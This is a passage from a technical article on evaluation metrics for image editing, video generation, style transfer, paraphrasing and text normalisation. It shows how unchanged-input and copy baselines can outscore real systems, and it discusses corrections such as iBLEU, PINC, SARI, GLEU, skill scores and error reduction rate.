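| 25 to 34 | 5,519 | 0.75 | 0.900 | −0.34 |

The pixel error in the third row is more than two and a half times as large as in the first, yet the judge's score is nearly the same. The judge's score shows a statistically significant drop only in the last row, whereas SSIM falls significantly in all three. The two other editors tested showed the same pattern for steps 10 to 15. SSIM fell significantly for both, and the judge's average moved by at most 0.16 points, which was not significant.

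Troeshestova and colleagues think SSIM overstates the harm. It drops sharply when a picture moves, grows or turns too slightly to notice, and a generator that works without the photograph for a few steps is likely to put things back slightly out of place. Chen and colleagues chose embeddings over L1 distance for a similar reason, although the two gave highly correlated results.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Nobody measured the shifts or checked the judge's preservation scores against people's. Chen and colleagues warn that models of this kind often overlook small, local changes, so the judge may have missed damage. A non-significant result also doesn't rule out some harm. For the larger FLUX2-Klein model, the plausible range for the change in the judge's score is −0.34 to +0.02.

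A benchmark builder can easily test the explanation by shifting each original by one or two pixels and scoring the result with every measure. If SSIM drops as far as it did in this experiment, a shift alone could account for the drop. The builder could also align the two pictures before comparing them, which removes the effect of a uniform shift.

The choice of measure affects which editor appears to preserve most. In ordinary editing, BAGEL had the best SSIM of the three editors, 0.960 against 0.939 for the larger FLUX2-Klein, but the judge gave BAGEL the lower score of the two, 7.90 against 8.70. A paper that reported only one of these measures could therefore name either editor as the more careful one.

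### A judge that ignores the edit

Judges have a clear advantage over masks because they can read the instruction. When the instruction is to move a car, a judge can allow the car's shadow to move with it and still penalize a missing dog. The difficulty is keeping its rating of the edit from affecting its rating of everything else.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *KRIS-Bench*, do this with separate prompts. Their benchmark has 1,267 edits that require some knowledge or reasoning, such as ripening a bananas' skin or moving an object to a described position. The consistency prompt gives the judge the original, the edited picture and the instruction. The judge first identifies everything that the instruction allows or requires to change and sets it aside. It then compares all the other elements, such as faces, clothing, background and lighting, and gives a score from 1 to 5:

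- 5 if everything else looks identical
- 4 if one very small detail differs
- 3 if one clear element has changed, such as a hairstyle
- 2 if two or more elements have noticeably changed
- 1 if most of the major details are different

Under the consistency prompt, the judge must not reward or penalise the requested change. Under a second prompt, which covers instruction following, the judge must instead ignore unintended changes. For this second score, the judge describes what has changed and what a perfect result would look like, then compares the two. In the prompt's example, the instruction is to make an apple as large as a watermelon, and the editor enlarges it only part of the way. That result scores 3 out of 5 for instruction following. The incomplete enlargement wouldn't affect the consistency score, because the instruction covers the apple's size.

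An unchanged picture should therefore get 5 for consistency and 1 for following the instruction, or 100 and 0 on the paper's reported scale. On edits that move objects or change the viewpoint, Step1X-Edit scores 64.25 for consistency and 8.00 for following the instruction, the latter fairly close to an unchanged picture's 0. GPT-Image-1 scores only slightly higher for consistency, at 69.50, but gets 73.25 for following the instruction.

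Wu and colleagues rescored everything with a second judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and found similar trends but very different score levels. On the same edits, GPT-Image-1's consistency score rose from 69.50 to 92.00 and Step1X-Edit's from 64.25 to 76.50, so the gap between them grew from about 5 points to more than 15. Either the first judge reports changes that aren't there or the second misses some that are. Giving both judges unchanged pictures would test the first possibility. Giving them pictures with known damage, like the tinted scenes that Patro and colleagues used, would test the second.

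### Videos that don't move

Some generation tasks have the same weakness, even though they aren't usually called editing. For example, an image-to-video system has to animate a still picture. The identity output is a video in which every frame is that picture.

VBench, a widely used set of measures for generated video, has several that compare frames with one another. *CAVC* (2026), a paper on faster generation of video with sound, and *Improving Motion in Image-to-Video Models via Adaptive Low-Pass Guidance* (2025) describe how they work:

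| VBench measure | What it calculates | Frozen video |
|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | Similarity of each frame's embedding to those of the first and the preceding frame | Best possible |
| Background consistency | The same, with embeddings from a different network | Best possible |
| Temporal flickering | Average pixel difference between frames | Best possible |
| Motion smoothness | Match between the real frames and those that software predicts from their neighbours | At or near the best |
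| Dynamic degree | Share of videos with enough movement | 0 |

Dynamic degree is included because of the other four measures. *Free4D* (2025) explains that a static video can score well on consistency, so an evaluator also has to check for motion. Software estimates how far each pixel moves from one frame to the next. The scorer then compares the speed of the fastest 5% of pixels with a threshold that depends on the resolution. The result is a yes or no, so a video that barely passes counts as much as one full of motion.

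*TSD* (2026), which presents a method for training faster video generators, tested these measures with two trivial changes. One change replaced every frame of a clip with its first frame, which raised all four frame-similarity scores above those of the original clip. The scores for aesthetic and image quality, which depend on single frames, stayed about the same. That leaves dynamic degree as the only one of these seven measures on which the original clip beats the frozen one.

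The second change was to shuffle the frames, which destroyed any sensible motion but raised dynamic degree from 0.69 to 0.97. The measure responds to any change between frames, so a system can score well with flicker, jumps or a shaking camera. A slow pan across the still picture is harder to detect. It would probably pass the motion threshold if it moved fast enough, and it would look smooth and fairly consistent, but nothing in the scene would move. An image-to-video benchmark should therefore score a frozen video, a shuffled one and a slow pan alongside the real systems.

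These faults affect comparisons between real systems. *TSD* reports that late in training, a rival method, DMD, produced clips that had little motion but scored higher on the frame-level measures. The new method led in the VBench total at that stage because of its higher dynamic degree. Since stillness helped DMD and shuffling can inflate dynamic degree, the paper relies mainly on people who compared the videos without knowing which method had made them.

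The trade-off also appears when a method is designed to add motion. *Frozen by the Mean* (2026) describes THAW, a method that raised dynamic degree on all three main models tested. Subject consistency and the flicker score both fell on the same two models. The paper treats these drops as a loss of temporal quality. That may be right, but the freezing test shows that ordinary motion also lowers frame similarity, so a drop in subject consistency alone can't show whether a dog changed breed or turned around.

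The flicker result is better evidence, because VBench calculates flicker only on nearly static clips, where motion should have little effect. But a method that adds motion can leave a different number of clips to score, and those clips may not be typical. Sample size is also a problem for dynamic degree, which the paper measured on only 72 videos per method, although it used 944 prompts for VBench as a whole. At a score of 0.69, the margin of error with 72 videos is about ±0.11, although comparing the methods prompt by prompt narrows it.

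Dynamic degree doesn't measure whether the right thing moved. If the prompt is "the dog jumps over the fence," a video of a dog trembling in place shouldn't pass. *AnyID* (2026), which presents a system that puts a given person or object into new videos, scores the requested appearance, motion and background separately. The system had the best results in the comparison, with 86.6% for appearance, 84.8% for background and 60.3% for motion. If the judge can recognise the requested motion, scoring it would give a frozen video no credit and a shuffled one little.

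### Faces pasted from the reference photograph

Systems like AnyID take a photograph of a person and a prompt such as "this woman laughing, seen from the side." The output should show the same woman with a new expression and from a new angle. Evaluations commonly check her identity by measuring the similarity between face embeddings of the output and the reference photograph. The easiest way to maximise that similarity is to paste the reference face into the new scene with its old expression and angle.

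MultiID-Bench, released in 2025 with the image generator WithAnyone, uses two photographs of each person to avoid rewarding a copied input. *AnyPhoto* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a generator of group pictures, describes each item as a target photograph of one to four people, a separate reference photograph of each person, and a prompt that describes the target. The system sees the references and the prompt but not the target. The main identity score measures the output's similarity to the faces in the target photograph. Similarity to the reference is a secondary score, and a copy-paste score shows whether the output is closer to the reference or to the target.

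One formula with this behaviour uses the angles between embeddings:

copy-paste = (angle from output to target − angle from output to reference) / angle from target to reference

The result is 1 when the output has the reference's face, −1 when it has the target's, and always somewhere between the two. Suppose the two photographs of the woman are 40 degrees apart. The similarities below are the cosines of the angles:

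| Face in the output | Similarity to reference | Similarity to target | Copy-paste score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted from the reference | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Same woman, 30 degrees from both | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Identical to the target | 0.77 | 1.00 | −1 |
| A stranger, 80 degrees from both | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |

The pasted face scores highest on similarity to the reference. On similarity to the target, the main measure, it scores only slightly below the honest attempt, because the reference and target photographs show the same woman. A results table should therefore include a row for the pasted face. The copy-paste score can't replace the main measure, because a stranger's face gets the same 0 as the honest attempt.

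Without a second photograph, evaluators have to infer copying from other scores. When Pan and colleagues asked models to make a new picture in the style of a reference, ACE had the highest similarity to the reference (0.802) and the lowest score for following the prompt (0.232). OmniGen scored 0.432 for similarity and 0.431 for following the prompt. After looking at the pictures, Pan and colleagues described ACE's problem as "copy-paste." When the task was to reproduce an object, ACE again had the highest similarity (0.878), but its prompt score (0.498) was in the middle of the five models. That was slightly above the prompt score of IP-Adapter, which had the second-highest similarity among the models that did all three reference tasks. High similarity is therefore a reason to check for copying, but it doesn't prove that a model copied.

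The same caution applies to *AnyID*, which attributes the top subject consistency score of a competing system, SkyReels-A2, to copy-paste. That may be true, but the explanation also favors *AnyID*'s own system, which scored lower on that measure. Readers could judge the explanation better if the results included a row for a video with the reference photograph pasted into every frame. Copying would be a likely explanation if SkyReels-A2 scored close to that video, but the paper would need other evidence if the video scored far higher.

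## Correcting text-overlap metrics for copied words

The copy-paste score for faces compares an output with both the picture the system received and the one it should have produced. Text researchers have used the same idea since at least 2011. BLEU compares an output only with the reference, so it gives points for copied words. Corrected metrics also compare the output with the input and subtract some of those points.

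### Copies that outscore the systems

In the sentiment comparison that Pang discussed in 2019, the 1,000 untouched input sentences from Yelp reviews had a BLEU of 31.4, while the best system had 22.5. A classifier found the requested sentiment in 2.4% of the untouched sentences and 84.3% of that system's outputs.

Some systems appear twice in the comparison because their developers stopped training at different points. The best one had a BLEU of 22.5 when its accuracy at changing the sentiment was 84.3%, and 16.3 when it was 89.7%. Another system's BLEU dropped from 11.2 to 7.6 as its accuracy rose from 52.5% to 79.2%. Copying the input is the extreme case of this tradeoff between BLEU and accuracy.

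Dai, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Style Transformer*, put a copier in the first row of their own results on the Yelp sentences. The last row below is a version of their system trained without the part that rewards a change of style:

| System | Style accuracy | BLEU against the reference | BLEU against the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input copy | 3.8% | 23 | 100 |
| Style Transformer, multi-class version | 87.7% | 20.3 | 54.9 |
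| Style Transformer, conditional version | 93.7% | 17.1 | 45.3 |
| Style Transformer without the style reward | 3.3% | 22.9 | not reported |

Without that reward, the model quickly learned to copy its input. Anyone choosing a version by its BLEU against the reference would have picked the one that copied.

Copying the input scores 31.4 in one comparison and 23 in the other, although both use the same 1,000 Yelp test sentences. The scores probably differ because Pang computed them with a standard translation script and Dai and colleagues used a Python library. A copier's score from another paper therefore can't replace running the copier again.

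Pang suggested that either the systems were no better than copying or BLEU alone is a bad measure of style transfer. For the Yelp systems, the accuracy column shows that the second explanation is correct. The answer is less clear for paraphrasing, because the task is to say the same thing in different words and papers on it often don't measure whether the words are different.

Mao and Lee (2019), in *Polly Want a Cracker*, compared copying with the best published paraphrasing results:

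| Data | BLEU of copying | Best published BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets that link to the same page | 65.3 | 45.7 |
| Duplicate questions from Quora | 41.6 | 43.5 |
| Captions of the same photograph | 19.0 | 44.0 |

On the tweets, copying still won with 42% of the words cut from the start of each one. It lost badly on the captions because people who describe a photograph independently tend to choose different words, and often different details. Raters in an earlier study gave pairs of captions 3.38 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.82 for the Quora pairs. The BLEU score for copying the input therefore depends largely on how the references were produced.

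Mao and Lee, like Pang, suggest that the models may be copying or that the metrics may be unsuitable, and both can be true. The papers they compared against showed only a few example outputs, so readers could not tell how much the models had changed the input text.

### Four corrections, worked through on one message

The input is the informal message from earlier, "Hey, can you send me the report by Friday?", and the reference is "Could you please send me the report by Friday?" The table gives scores out of 100 for four outputs. SARI here counts only single words, to keep the arithmetic short.

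| Output | BLEU | iBLEU, weight 0.9 | PINC | SARI | GLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The message, unchanged | 61 | 45 | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| The message with "Monday" for "Friday" | 47 | 33 | 14 | 27 | 0 |
| "I would be grateful to receive the report by Friday" | 26 | 21 | 72 | 38 | 26 |
| The reference itself | 100 | 84 | 38 | 100 | 100 |

Even the version with the wrong day has a higher BLEU score than the good rewrite in the third row. Some corrections fix more of this problem than others.

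**iBLEU** subtracts the output's BLEU against the input. Sun and Zhou (2012), in *Joint Learning of a Dual SMT System for Paraphrase Generation*, define it with a weight α between 0 and 1:

iBLEU = α × BLEU(output, reference) − (1 − α) × BLEU(output, input)

At α = 0.9, the unchanged message scores 0.9 × 61 − 0.1 × 100 = 45. The good rewrite has a BLEU of 26 against both sentences, so it scores 0.9 × 26 − 0.1 × 26 = 21. The penalty narrows the gap, but the copy still scores higher. The penalty for a pure copy is always 100 × (1 − α) points.

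**PINC** ignores the reference and measures only how new the output's wording is. Chen and Dolan, in *Collecting Highly Parallel Data for Paraphrase Evaluation*, calculate the share of the output's n-grams that do not occur in the input, for runs of one to four words, and average the four shares. For the good rewrite, this is

(6/10 + 6/9 + 6/8 + 6/7) / 4 ≈ 0.72

A copy always scores 0 on PINC, and so does a truncated copy, because PINC counts new runs of words, not omissions. The wrong day gets 14 points because "Monday" is a new word. PINC doesn't measure whether a new word is right, so Chen and Dolan designed it for use alongside BLEU.

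**SARI**, a measure from text simplification, separately scores the words a system adds, keeps and deletes. For added and kept words, it combines precision (the share of the system's decisions that match the reference) and recall (the share of the decisions in the reference that the system made) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For deleted words, it uses only precision. SARI is the average of the three scores, normally calculated over runs of one to four words.

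The reference adds "could" and "please", deletes "hey" and "can", and keeps the other seven words. The unchanged message adds nothing, so it scores 0 for additions. It keeps nine words, and the reference keeps seven of them, so precision is 7/9, recall is 7/7, and the score for kept words is 0.875. It deletes nothing, so its precision for deletions is 0/0. If that counts as 0, SARI is (0 + 0.875 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.29.

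The good rewrite also gets 0 for additions, because none of its six new words is in the reference. It keeps four of the seven words it should, for a score of 0.73, and two of its five deletions match the reference, for a score of 0.40. Its SARI is (0 + 0.73 + 0.40)/3 ≈ 0.38. Scoring runs of up to four words increases the good rewrite's lead over the copy from 9 points to 15.

That result depends on how the software treats 0/0. Some implementations count it as 1, which gives the unchanged message full marks for deletions and raises its SARI from 29 to 63, well above the good rewrite's 38. They do this because counting 0/0 as 0 would limit the correct output to 33 when an input needs no change. A safer rule is to count 0/0 as 1 only when the reference also deletes nothing. Before using any SARI software, it's worth scoring unchanged copies of two sentences, one that needs a change and one that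 doesn't.

**GLEU**, a measure from grammar correction, changes BLEU's fractions. (An unrelated translation measure has the same name.) For each run length, the numerator is the number of runs that the output shares with the reference, minus the number that it shares with the input but not with the reference. The unchanged message therefore has the fractions

(7 − 2)/9, (5 − 3)/8, (4 − 3)/7 and (3 − 3)/6

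The last fraction is 0, and because GLEU multiplies the four fractions together as BLEU does, the score is 0. The good rewrite keeps none of the words that the reference replaced, so its GLEU equals its BLEU of 26.

An unchanged copy can still get a fairly high GLEU when few words need correcting, as in proofreading. Suppose a sentence of 20 different words has one wrong word near the middle, and the reference replaces it with one new word. An unchanged copy gets a BLEU of 86 and a GLEU of 71. The GLEU is lower because it doubles the deduction for each run of words that should have changed. A GLEU of 75 could therefore come from a system that does little more than copy.

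### How the weight in iBLEU picks the winner

Suppose a copy has a BLEU of 30 against the references, and a real paraphrase has a BLEU of 20 against the references and 35 against the input. The ranking depends on the weight:

| Weight α | Copy | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27 − 10 = 17 | 18 − 3.5 = 14.5 |
| 0.8 | 24 − 20 = 4 | 16 − 7 = 9 |

If the copy leads by *D* points of BLEU against the reference, and the paraphrase has a BLEU of *S* against the input, the two tie at

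α = (100 − *S*) / (100 − *S* + *D*)

Here the copy and the good rewrite tie at a weight of 65/75, or about 0.87. For the formal message they tie at 0.68, so the good rewrite would beat the copy only at a weight below the range of 0.7 to 0.9 that Sun and Zhou recommend. A benchmark builder can find the tie for a few outputs that people consider good and choose a weight below it, or drop iBLEU if the weight would have to be very low.

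In *Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models*, Niu, Yavuz and colleagues (2020) compared copying the input with more than 20 sets of model results on Quora questions. Copying had the highest BLEU, 31.0, and the highest iBLEU, 24.8, even though iBLEU penalizes overlap with the input. They conclude that neither metric is reliable for paraphrasing.

The iBLEU figure for the copied input looks like a mistake. At a weight of 0.9, which fits their other numbers, a copy with a BLEU of 31.0 should score 27.9 − 10 = 17.9, but they subtracted only about 3.1 points for overlap instead of 10. They subtracted 3.04 points from each of the four models they ran themselves, although these models surely didn't all overlap with the input to the same degree. The numbers fit if the code compared the input with the reference instead of with each output, which would give every model the same penalty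 and make iBLEU rank them exactly as BLEU does.

With the right penalty, copying the input would fall just below the two best earlier systems, which both scored 18.0. That is still a poor result for a metric designed to penalize copying. At a weight of 0.8, copying would score 4.8 and the better of those two systems would score about 11.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Selectively Learn for Weakly-supervised Paraphrase Generation*, cite the finding that earlier unsupervised methods do worse than copying, but they don't report a score for copying in their own results. Their system has a BLEU of 29.3 on Quora questions, slightly below the 31.0 that Niu and colleagues found for copying. Different software or test questions could explain so small a difference, and scoring copied questions with the same code would have shown whether they did. The comparison matters because a paraphrasing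 method can return its input unchanged. In one of their examples, a rival method that translates a question into another language and back returned a question about Bollywood movies word for word.

Some shared tasks, in which many teams submit systems for the same test, report a score for unchanged input. TextDetox, where teams rewrite toxic messages in civil language, includes a baseline named Duplicate that returns every message unchanged. Each team can then compare its score with the baseline's on the same items, using the same scorer.

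### Whether different wording deserves credit

One objection to these penalties is that they reward difference for its own sake. If a message is already nearly formal, the best edit changes one word, and a metric that penalizes overlap with the input will penalize that edit too.

A metric that Niu and colleagues propose shows how severe this can be. BERT-iBLEU replaces the reference with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of individual words in the output and the input by their embeddings. It combines this with the output's distance from the input in a weighted harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either part is low:

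BERT-iBLEU = 5 / (4 / BERTScore + 1 / (1 − BLEU(output, input)))

BLEU runs from 0 to 1 here. A copy scores 0 because its distance from the input is 0. But if a system perfectly corrects one word in a 20-word sentence, its output has a BLEU of 0.86 against the input, so it can't score above about 0.45 even with a BERTScore of 1. A rewrite that changes half the words, some of them wrongly, could easily score higher.

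Niu and colleagues built BERT-iBLEU for paraphrasing, where penalizing copied words is easier to defend because different wording is the target attribute. In that task, PINC and the penalty in iBLEU measure target success. The researchers told raters to prefer the more different of two equally faithful paraphrases and to treat a copy as a bad one. When both raters preferred the same output, BERT-iBLEU matched their preference in 68.9% of cases, BLEU in 45.3% and iBLEU in 39.4%. These figures support BERT-iBLEU as a measure of what the raters were asked to judge, but they are not evidence that it would suit formality or grammar tasks, where new wording is not itself a goal.

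Even in paraphrasing, too strong a penalty does damage. Sun and Zhou tuned a translation system to maximise iBLEU at several weights, and two people rated 100 outputs at each setting, which makes 200 ratings:

| Weight α | "Almost same" wording as the input | Meaning fully kept | Cannot be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 62 | 114 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 23 | 92 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 91 | 19 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 60 | 35 |

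A small penalty removed most of the near-copies but reduced accuracy somewhat. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 removed a few more but nearly doubled the number of unusable ratings, and below 0.6 the sentences became incomprehensible. This was partly because this system had few ways to rephrase a sentence without breaking it. A modern language model has more, but it can also run out of rewordings that keep the meaning.

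Chen and Dolan answer the objection by reporting two separate scores, BLEU against many references for meaning and PINC for novelty. They let the user decide how to weigh them, since a word processor that suggests rewordings, for example, needs accuracy more than variety. *Evaluating prose style transfer with the Bible* (Carlson, Riddell and Rockmore, 2018) follows this advice in testing two kinds of system trained to turn one English Bible translation into the style of another. One is Moses, an older statistical translation program, and the other is Seq2Seq, a neural network. The copier's BLEU comes from the paper's comparison of the full texts, while the systems' scores come from four books held out for testing, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

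| Task | Copy: BLEU | Copy: PINC | Moses: BLEU | Moses: PINC | Seq2Seq: BLEU | Seq2Seq: PINC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King James to American Standard | 68.7 | 0 | 71.2 | 16.8 | 65.6 | 24.7 |
| Basic English to American Standard | 22.8 | 0 | 31.3 | 47.0 | 30.2 | 56.8 |
| Young's Literal to Basic English | 9.4 | 0 | 24.0 | 66.5 | 24.9 | 72.5 |

In the first row, BLEU alone would rank the copier between the two real systems, but its PINC score shows that it is copying. The PINC scores also show that Moses changes less than Seq2Seq on every task, which matches what Carlson and colleagues saw when they read the outputs.

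But a higher PINC isn't necessarily better. One verse in Basic English uses "any evil liver" to mean a person who lives badly. The Moses system kept the phrase, while Seq2Seq wrote "And the liver shall not sin, nor the transgression of God", which is full of new word sequences but makes no sense.

The reference's PINC is a useful guide to how much a system should change. For the formal message, the reference scores 38 and the good rewrite scores 72. The higher score reflects a different way of doing the job and doesn't make the rewrite better than the reference. The King James and American Standard texts are so similar that a perfect system would have a low PINC on that pair. A system that scores far below the reference probably leaves too much unchanged, and one that scores far above it may be making changes nobody asked for.

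SARI and GLEU avoid the objection differently, by using the references to determine which words should have been removed. Both give the perfect one-word correction full marks. However, they rely too heavily on the references. The good rewrite of the message got no credit for any of its six new words because the one person who wrote the reference had chosen others. More references per item reduce this problem, but they cost money and never cover every good answer. References are usually adequate for grammar, where most errors have only a few good corrections, but they are a weak guide to which additions are right for formality or politeness, where a sentence has dozens of good versions.

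### A test set that separates wording from meaning

Despite its flaws, overlap has done reasonably well in comparisons with human ratings. *Mind the Style Gap* (Pauli et al., 2025) suggests that the comparisons may be at fault. Researchers usually test a metric on outputs from existing style transfer systems. If the good outputs happen to resemble their inputs and the bad ones don't, a metric that only measures resemblance will appear to measure preserved content.

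One test set of 500 outputs has two rewrites of each source sentence, and the rewrite closer to the source wording is the less accurate one. It changes the style less and contains a deliberate error, such as a swapped name, a missing fact or an invented detail. The freer rewrite changes the style a lot and keeps the content. In one example, the task was to make the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" sound more positive. The close rewrite wrongly has the president enjoying lunch with "the Brazilian first lady", while the freer one keeps both presidents and adds praise.

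The researchers wrote 100 of the outputs by hand, changing sentiment or removing toxic language. GPT-4o-mini generated the other 400, which make headlines catchier, emails more polite, requests more persuasive and informal sentences formal. Three people rated every output for content and style on a five-point scale. Their content ratings agreed well, and the average style rating was 4.27, so most of the rewrites had the requested style.

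The table shows how closely each metric followed the human ratings of content. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship. The first column of numbers gives the average over five existing collections of system outputs.

| Metric | Existing system outputs | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU against the input | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Cosine similarity of sentence embeddings | 0.62 | 0.01 |
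| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT, a network trained on human ratings | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| QuestEval, which compares answers to questions about the two texts | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Pauli and colleagues' own measure, larger version | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B, told which style was requested | 0.64 | 0.82 |

BERTScore and BLEURT look slightly better than asking a large language model on the existing collections, but are far worse on the new set. On the sentiment items alone, BLEU's correlation was −0.82, meaning it nearly always scored the rewrite with the error higher. BLEU computed against human-written references was still negatively correlated, at −0.50 for sentiment and −0.45 for toxic language.

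Pauli and colleagues conclude that a content metric has to take the requested style into account. Their results support this, but they deliberately put the errors in the close rewrites, which was bound to hurt any measure of resemblance. BLEU's correlation of −0.17 therefore does not indicate how it would do on a typical system's outputs. The test does establish that the earlier correlations, of 0.57 and above for the similarity measures, depended on the mix of outputs and can vanish when that mix changes. Systems have changed a lot since some of those collections appeared, and a current language model is more likely to produce a free but faithful rewrite, which overlap metrics underrate.

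The new set contains no unchanged copies, since every output was supposed to have the new style, but Pauli and colleagues designed their own content metric to give a copy a high score. A language model estimates how probable each word of the output is under three instructions: to rewrite the sentence in the requested style, to paraphrase it, and to repeat it. The metric takes the highest of the three probabilities for each word and averages the logarithms of these highest values. A word therefore counts as an error only if it is improbable under all three instructions, and every word of a copy is probable under the instruction to repeat.

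Their measure of style strength uses the same three probabilities. It takes each word's probability under the style instruction and subtracts the higher of the other two, so a copy should score around zero or below. It needs no references or trained classifier, but it is less reliable than the content measure. With the larger model, its correlation with human style ratings was 0.48 on the new set and 0.02 on one collection of simplified sentences. The prompted Llama model reached 0.59 on that collection.

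## Scoring the gain over the unchanged input

GLEU and iBLEU take away credit for copied words inside their own formulas. A simpler correction works with almost any metric. The evaluator scores the unchanged input first, then reports how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score a system has covered:

gain = (system score − identity score) / (perfect score − identity score)

Suppose a text has 1,000 words and 100 of them are misspelled. A copier gets the other 900 right, so its accuracy is 90%. A spelling corrector with 92% accuracy sounds nearly perfect, but it has covered only two of the ten points that were left:

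(92 − 90) / (100 − 90) = 20%

The copier now scores 0 and a perfect system scores 100%. A system that spoils more words than it corrects gets a negative score.

On a single test set, this rescaling can't change the ranking, because it applies the same subtraction and division to every score. In the Yelp sentiment comparison, copying had a higher BLEU than any system, so the best system's rescaled score is −13%, even though it changed the sentiment of most sentences as requested. Rescaling makes this problem with BLEU obvious but doesn't fix it.

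### Finley's tornado forecasts

The idea goes back to an argument about weather. In the spring of 1884, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast twice a day whether each of 18 districts would have a tornado. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the pooled results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
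| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times (28 + 2,680), or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. NOAA, the US weather agency, gives the same figures in its own history.

Never forecasting a tornado is the equivalent of copying the input. With that as the zero point, Finley's score is

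(2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752) = −44/51 ≈ −0.86

Finley gained 28 correct forecasts by predicting tornadoes and lost 72 through false alarms. He did better in some months. His eight-hour forecasts in May caught 8 of 14 tornadoes with only 2 false alarms, for a score of +0.43. In March he caught 6 of 13 with 37 false alarms, for a score of −2.38.

It would be odd to conclude that the country was better off with no forecasts. Percentage correct treats a missed tornado and a false alarm as equally bad, and rescaling it keeps that assumption. Finley's critics proposed other scores, now called skill scores because they measure success beyond what some unskilled forecaster would achieve:

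| Score | What it calculates | Finley | Never forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled accuracy | Gain over never forecasting | −0.86 | 0 |
| Gilbert, 1884 | Tornadoes caught beyond chance, as a share of those possible | 0.216 | 0 |
| Peirce, 1884 | Share of tornadoes forecast, minus the share of quiet periods with a false alarm | 0.523 | 0 |
| Doolittle, 1888 | Gain in accuracy over random forecasts | 0.355 | 0 |

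Doolittle's score uses the rescaling formula with a different baseline, a forecaster who issues 100 tornado warnings, as many as Finley did, but at random. On average, that forecaster would correctly forecast about 1.8 tornadoes and make about 2,655.6 correct forecasts in all, so Finley's score is (2,708 − 2,655.6) / (2,803 − 2,655.6) ≈ 0.355. Gilbert applied the same correction for chance to only the 123 occasions on which a tornado was forecast or occurred, which gives (28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) ≈ 0.216.

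On all three, Finley beats the forecaster who never warns, because each is now compared with a separate baseline. The forecaster who never warns is compared with random forecasts that also contain no warnings, so the two tie. A ranking can therefore change when the baseline depends on the system being scored.

Meteorologists still use these scores, mostly under later names. Doolittle's is now called the Heidke skill score, after Heidke, who proposed it again in 1926. Doolittle himself had a low opinion of it. He objected to averaging two unlike kinds of forecast, and wrote that correcting such an average for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent." The separate numbers are more informative. Finley predicted 55% of the tornadoes, and 72% of his warnings were false alarms. Whether such warnings are worth issuing depends on how much harm they prevent and how much expense and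 disruption they cause.

### Error reduction rate in text normalisation

Text normalisation turns the spelling of social media posts into standard spelling, word by word, so that "most social pple r troublesome" becomes "most social people are troublesome." Most words need no change, and van der Goot (2019), in *MoNoise*, proposed applying the rescaling formula to accuracy, under the name error reduction rate. MultiLexNorm2026 (2026), a competition in 17 languages, writes it as counts:

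ERR = (TP − FP) / (TP + FN)

TP is the number of words the system corrected, FP the number of good words it changed, and FN the number of words that needed a change and didn't get the right one. Finley's counts give (28 − 72) / (28 + 23), the same −0.86 as before.

The 2019 paper mistakenly gives the copier's accuracy as the share of words that need changing, rather than the share that don't. An implementation that followed this definition would score the spelling corrector above at 91% instead of 20%.

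Dividing the gain by the room for improvement matters here because that room differs so much between languages. In the competition's data, 3.99% of Thai words need a change, compared with 47.47% of Indonesian words. A system that copies its input unchanged therefore gets 96% accuracy in Thai, while reaching 96% in Indonesian would require eliminating about 92% of the errors.

The winning system in the 2021 competition, described in *ÚFAL at MultiLexNorm 2021* (2021), had an average error reduction rate of 67.3%, against 53.6% for the runner-up. In *MultiLexNorm++* (2026), Buaphet, Nguyen and colleagues retrained that system without its synthetic data, added five Asian languages and compared it with pipelines built on large language models. Across all 17 languages, the retrained ÚFAL system averaged 53.6%, the GPT-4o pipeline 53.5%, and a lookup table of the most frequent replacements 38.3%.

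On Korean, the lookup table scored 6.35% and every other system scored below zero, from −2.38% for ÚFAL to −14.82% for Llama 3.3. An unchanged copy, which scores zero, would have come second of seven. F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall, doesn't show this because it can't go below 0. ÚFAL's F1 was 25.4, well above the lookup table's 15.7.

Error reduction rate is also flawed, because it doesn't penalize a system for replacing one wrong word with a more misleading one. If a system wrongly changes "pple" to "apple," it gets the same score as for leaving the word alone, because the word is wrong either way. A reader could probably have guessed the intended word from "pple," but "apple" would mislead them.

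### Do-nothing baselines in post-editing

Automatic post-editing software corrects the output of a translation system. The annual WMT competition has had a track for it since 2015, and *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* (2019) explains that the official baseline leaves the translations unchanged. The organisers score these raw translations against versions that people have corrected. The main measure is translation edit rate (TER), the number of edits needed to turn an output into the corrected version, divided by the length of that version, so lower is better.

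That baseline became harder to beat as translation improved. *MS-UEdin Submission to the WMT2018 APE Shared Task* (2018) reports a gain of about 10 BLEU points over the output of an older statistical translator. Every team had weak results on output from a neural translator, and the paper suggests that none would have beaten the baseline if as much effort had gone into the translator as into the post-editing systems. *UdS Submission for the WMT 19 Automatic Post-Editing Task* (2019) noted that the neural translations were so good that few of the training examples contained real corrections.

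Kanojia, Sindhujan and colleagues (2026), in *IndicQE-APE*, ran three current language models on translations from English into four Indian languages. The table uses a TER that counts characters. The gains are calculated from the published scores, with 0 as the perfect score:

| English to | Unedited translation | Best of three systems | Gain | Translations that people left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
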